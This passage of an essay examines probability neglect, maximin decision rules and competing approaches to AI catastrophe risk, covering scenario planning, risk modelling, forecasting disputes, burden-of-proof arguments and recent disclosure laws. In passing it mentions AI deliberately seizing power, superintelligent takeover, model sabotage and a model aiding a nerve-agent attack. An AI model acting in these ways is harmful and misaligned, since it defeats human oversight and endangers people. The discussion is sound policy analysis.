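Even planners who mean to consider likelihood may find it hard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how frightening an outcome is while disregarding how likely it is. His *Probability Neglect* (2002) relies heavily on an experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and to state how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The bad outcome was losing $20 for some people and a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock for others.

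The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Making the bad outcome 99 times as likely multiplied the median payment by 18 for the money but raised it by less than half for the shock.

Sunstein then ran his own experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average amount students said they would pay from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, it rose from about $133 to $241. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference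 was not statistically significant.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), by Sunstein and Zeckhauser, reports starker results. When the cancer was described vividly, people would pay the same amount even if the risk was ten times as high. They also wanted the same sum to accept an electric shock whether its chance was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

The underlying theory is open to some doubt. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, reports that a large project called Many Labs 2 failed to replicate another experiment from the 2001 paper, about attractive prizes, and found a small effect in the opposite direction. The replication did not test the finding about shocks, but it weakens the broader claim that strong feelings of any kind make people less sensitive to probability.

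Some of Sunstein's evidence supports Clarke's argument. In one study, people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million, although nothing in the questions was especially frightening. In another, researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was one in four million per trip, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. People often treat a small probability as zero, which is the habit Clarke criticises in planners. Sunstein points out that a risk of one in 500,000 may be worth ignoring for one person, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will be harmed.

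Giving a probability with a frightening scenario may not be enough to correct the opposite mistake, overreacting to the danger. Sunstein describes research comparing nuclear waste, which tends to provoke outrage, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that does not. Outrage affected people's sense of threat almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with everyday risks, outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold difference. Yet Sunstein also advises governments to describe the worst case rather than the statistics when they want the public to take a real danger more seriously. Clarke's method suits that purpose well, but using it to set a budget is much riskier unless someone who has not just been picturing the disaster checks the figures.

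### When maximin is defensible

Probability neglect is a mistake only when people can assign a probability. Sunstein accepted in 2002 that people who cannot do so might do well to focus on the worst case. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to state when maximin is reasonable under this kind of uncertainty, and Sunstein (2024) discusses his argument in detail in *‘We simply do not know’*. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option is clearly more sensible.

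Gardiner takes his conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about any gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would otherwise risk an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

Gardiner's conditions deal with part of the problem in the power plant example. Before the planner considers shortages, not building guarantees 0, and the conditions support not building if nobody can estimate the chance of a meltdown and the country has little use for the extra 10. Once the planner includes shortages, the best guarantee is −1,000, and any government would care very much about doing better than that. The conditions then no longer support maximin, so the planner does not have to build merely because someone has imagined a worse disaster.

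But the planner still has to decide whether the shortages are realistic enough to include. If "realistic" means "not too improbable", the planner is using probability to decide after all.

Gardiner thinks that climate change meets his conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that societies care a great deal about that cost, since more expensive energy could increase unemployment and poverty. He also sees a dilemma in the requirement to care little about gains. A strict requirement makes the principle close to trivial, because anyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, while a loose one means the planner must weigh the gains against the danger, which the principle gives no way to do. Gardiner also applied his conditions to genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein says now looks badly out of date.

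In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but then an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same precautions. A more interesting condition is Knight's uncertainty, where such an analysis is impossible. The publisher's summary of his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe* goes further, saying that governments may need maximin when they lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

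In his 2024 paper, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much would be lost by avoiding it, when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose that a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a government that can easily absorb the loss should probably allow the technology. If the possible loss were a catastrophe and the benefits were modest, a ban would make sense. Neither conclusion requires probabilities, but the government must be able to judge roughly how much better or worse each outcome is than the others.

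The questions lead to clear answers only when the potential losses on one side are much larger than those on the other. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser but serious dangers, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Eliminating the risk of even one catastrophe might use up the money for everything else. When the potential losses are large on both sides, he says, "some kind of judgment must be made", and decision theory cannot specify it.

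Other philosophers doubt that a general precautionary rule exists. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single formula can capture precaution, which it compares to the varied practices of navigators. Martin Peterson produced formal results to show that precautionary decision rules conflict with basic requirements of rational choice. Defenders answered that his results don't apply when probabilities are unknown or values are hard to compare, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to both cases.

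A planner can give worst cases extra weight and still consider other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding as if the odds were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. The other is risk avoidance, or giving more weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. In both cases, the planner chooses how much extra weight to give.

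Sunstein's questions would have been enough to justify buses for New Orleans without a precise probability of flooding, because the buses were cheap compared with the lives at stake. Rebuilding the levees to withstand a much stronger hurricane would have cost far more, and the case for it would have depended on how likely such a storm was.

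## How is possibilistic thinking used and contested in debates about AI catastrophe?

Few writers on AI catastrophe cite Clarke, though Montgomery and Nelson do in their Brookings paper on security planning. Many others don't mention him but start from the same difficulty, the lack of a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds of one. They disagree about whether to estimate the odds anyway, and about what governments may do without an estimate.

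### Scenarios for military AI

Montgomery and Nelson use possibilistic thinking because they consider the probabilities of outcomes in AI-based conflict nearly impossible to calculate. Planners who rely on probabilities anyway tend to treat small ones as zero. Before September 2001, for example, American agencies did not act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons because they considered such a plot highly unlikely. Planners without a good estimate also use mental shortcuts, such as expecting the next threat to resemble the last one.

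Even specialists can make bad probability estimates. Montgomery and Nelson cite Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who once gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025. Yudkowsky later called the statement "complete gibberish".

Their versions of Clarke's two tests exclude much AI speculation. The minimal-rewrite test rules out scenarios that depend on an imminent "singularity", a near-term breakthrough in the scale of quantum computing, or machine-learning methods that do not exist. The capability test requires a realistic scenario to allow for the time it takes to buy and test a new system.

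These judgements date from 2020, and a test based on existing capabilities works only if planners keep updating their view of those capabilities.

Montgomery and Nelson also warn that scenarios can mislead their readers. Extra detail can make a story seem more plausible than it is, and exotic scenarios can crowd out ordinary ones, as surprise attacks did in RAND's work on nuclear war. Their AI example is the "paperclip apocalypse", in which a machine built to make paperclips exterminates humanity in a war over resources. They call it extraordinarily implausible and say it distracts from more likely dangers, including an AI that deliberately seizes power. Fiction can mislead policymakers in the same way. President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise.

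As a remedy, they suggest commissioning a varied set of scenarios, including commonplace ones. But calling one danger "more likely" than another is a judgement about probability, which they had said planners could hardly make. Their advice works only if planners can at least roughly rank dangers by likelihood.

### Writing the scenario before pricing it

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to get that ranking. They do not cite Clarke, but they also begin with imagined disasters. They think the problem with AI goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, in which people know the possible events but not their probabilities, because with AI nobody can even list the events. With a new drug, by contrast, a regulator may worry about liver damage, but doctors already know what that looks like, so the main question is how often the drug will cause it.

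Carpenter and colleagues take their model from an American terrorism insurance programme, which sends insurers a description of an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind's speed and direction given. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets an insurer work out which of its customers would be affected.

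One team would describe an AI catastrophe in detail, and separate underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would combine their figures with estimates from real events, publish the result and begin another round. In one example, a terrorist asks an AI model for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. The story should include at least one point where someone could have prevented the loss by acting differently, much as Clarke uses counterfactuals. In this example, the terrorist's questions could trigger a warning that sends security agencies to check laboratories for the ingredients.

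If one type of event is expected to happen λ times a year, with an average loss of ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who does no organised speculation will notice only a fraction π of this risk and will underestimate it by (1 − π)λξ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event has a yearly rate of one in 1,000 and would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year, and an analyst with π = 0.2 misses $40 million of it.

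This result is nearly true by construction, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate. If the speculators exaggerate, the analyst who ignored them may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues therefore keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the writers can imagine something horrific and the underwriters can reply that it will almost never happen. They add that regulators should not adopt the most restrictive response just because an exercise concluded with the end of the world.

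The separation is a sensible defence against probability neglect, since the people who set the figures did not write the scenario. But the insurance precedent is weaker than it looks. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate the size of their losses. Underwriters of AI catastrophes would also have to estimate how often such catastrophes happen, which is harder, and they have no data on it.

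### Estimating the risk in coarse bands

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have long used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. They break an accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why this method does not transfer easily to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

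Their version therefore begins with a systematic search for what could go wrong. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the actions open to it and the areas of society it could affect. They ask what harm each might lead to, instead of starting with the dangers people already talk about. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm and estimate its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They record the assumptions behind each estimate so that others can see which have failed.

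A band is less precise than a single figure, but someone still has to choose it without a record of past cases. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other difficulties. One is that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because modellers can study only a few scenarios and the total leaves out the rest. A lower bound may be good enough for deciding which defence to improve first, but certifying a system as safe requires an upper bound or a worst case, which brings the advocates of quantification close to Clarke's worst-case reasoning.

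Another difficulty is that most models treat the steps of a scenario as independent. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The attack succeeds one time in 10,000 if the steps are independent, but one time in ten if a single underlying ability decides all four. Jackson and colleagues think such links are likely, since an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling the links is laborious, because ten parameters form 45 pairs.

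There have also been no AI catastrophes of the kind these models describe, so researchers cannot check the final figure against records the way insurers check flood models. They can test individual steps in a model, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers perform with help from AI. They can also compare several models. If these disagree about annual damage but rank defences in the same order, a planner can still use the ranking.

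### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a reliable theory. For asteroid strikes, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to calculate how large an impact would be catastrophic. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past events and no such theory, so they regard the published figures as guesses.

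Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts gave figures from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among forecasters with strong general records was 0.38 per cent. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

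A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show whose estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still overestimate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000.

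Clarke shares Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that unprecedented disasters have no usable probability distribution, but he infers that planners should look at the consequences whatever the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such probability estimates, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The unreliability of the estimates equally supports Clarke's suspicion of officials who offer small, comforting probabilities and Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion of forecasters who offer large, alarming ones.

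A political principle separates them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In a footnote, they therefore put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions and leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) claims that restrictions on who may build powerful AI models would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. This is itself a forecast with no past cases behind it. The paper argues that if only a few companies may build such models, many applications will depend on the same model and share its flaws, as computers running Microsoft Windows shared the flaws that worms exploited in the 2000s. The argument is reasonable, but it describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Someone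 who accepts it as a guide to policy can hardly reject every argument for restrictions that does the same.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) recommends screening synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their software. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They resemble Clarke's advice on hurricanes and chemical spills, which is to prepare the places where disaster will strike.

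Resilience is less useful against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some policies they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend pursuing these policies cautiously, so part of their programme fails their own test that a policy should at least do no harm if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

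*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenario planning because they let people see who has predicted AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for milestones such as test scores and economic effects. The reply does not answer their point that nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction.

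### The case for a low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) places the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a risk. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price does not cite Clarke, and his principle is about expected loss, so it relies on probability throughout.

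Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Price thinks wrongly dismissing an existential risk is by far the worse mistake, so anyone who wants to dismiss one needs an exceptionally strong case.

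Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Few arguments could meet that standard. Suppose a critic is 99 per cent sure that AI poses no existential risk, and the chance of catastrophe if the critic is wrong is one in 1,000. The chance of error alone then creates a risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times Price's limit. The comparison is loose, since airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and nobody has said what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI.

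Price's argument is persuasive about what deserves attention, but banning something requires much more justification than taking its risks seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that researchers should study extinction from AI and still oppose restrictions. They want strong evidence before restricting AI, as a court does before convicting someone, while Price wants strong evidence before dismissing the danger, as a doctor does before sending home a patient with chest pain. Douglas's examples support both attitudes because they concern different decisions.

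### Present harms and gradual ones

Part of *Nature*'s complaint was that talk of doomsday takes attention from harms that AI is already causing. Price replies that people can care about both, and that decisions made now may limit the choices available later. But he concedes that time and money are finite, so the complaint has some force wherever the two concerns compete for the same regulators or research funds.

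A related objection is that worst-case scenarios tend to depict sudden disasters. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one. In the latter, lesser harms such as manipulation and cyberattacks gradually weaken institutions until society collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

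*Dark Speculation* has this blind spot because its model divides losses into a slow drift and sudden jumps, and Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out the drift. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is also a worst case, and it resembles Clarke's account of Tenerife, where many small causes combined. Her objection is a reason for planners to extend worst-case thinking to slow disasters rather than abandon it.

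### Who has to prove what

Recent laws place some of the burden on AI developers. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's Senate Bill 53 covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold specifies the size of the harm but gives no figure for its probability. Developers must publish their assessments of these risks and their plans for reducing them. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Both laws resemble the weak precautionary principle, since they apply before harm is proven but require disclosure rather than a halt. The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans some uses of AI as an "unacceptable risk".

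Publishing an assessment still doesn't settle how much the developer has to show. In March 2026, the independent evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic published a broader report in August. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, that report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

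Suppose an outside reviewer of such a report concludes that a model is probably safe, but that the developer's evidence does not rule out a catastrophe. The review supports releasing the model if critics have to show that it is dangerous, but counts against release if the developer has to rule the danger out, as Price's principle implies. The two sides could therefore accept every finding and still disagree about release.
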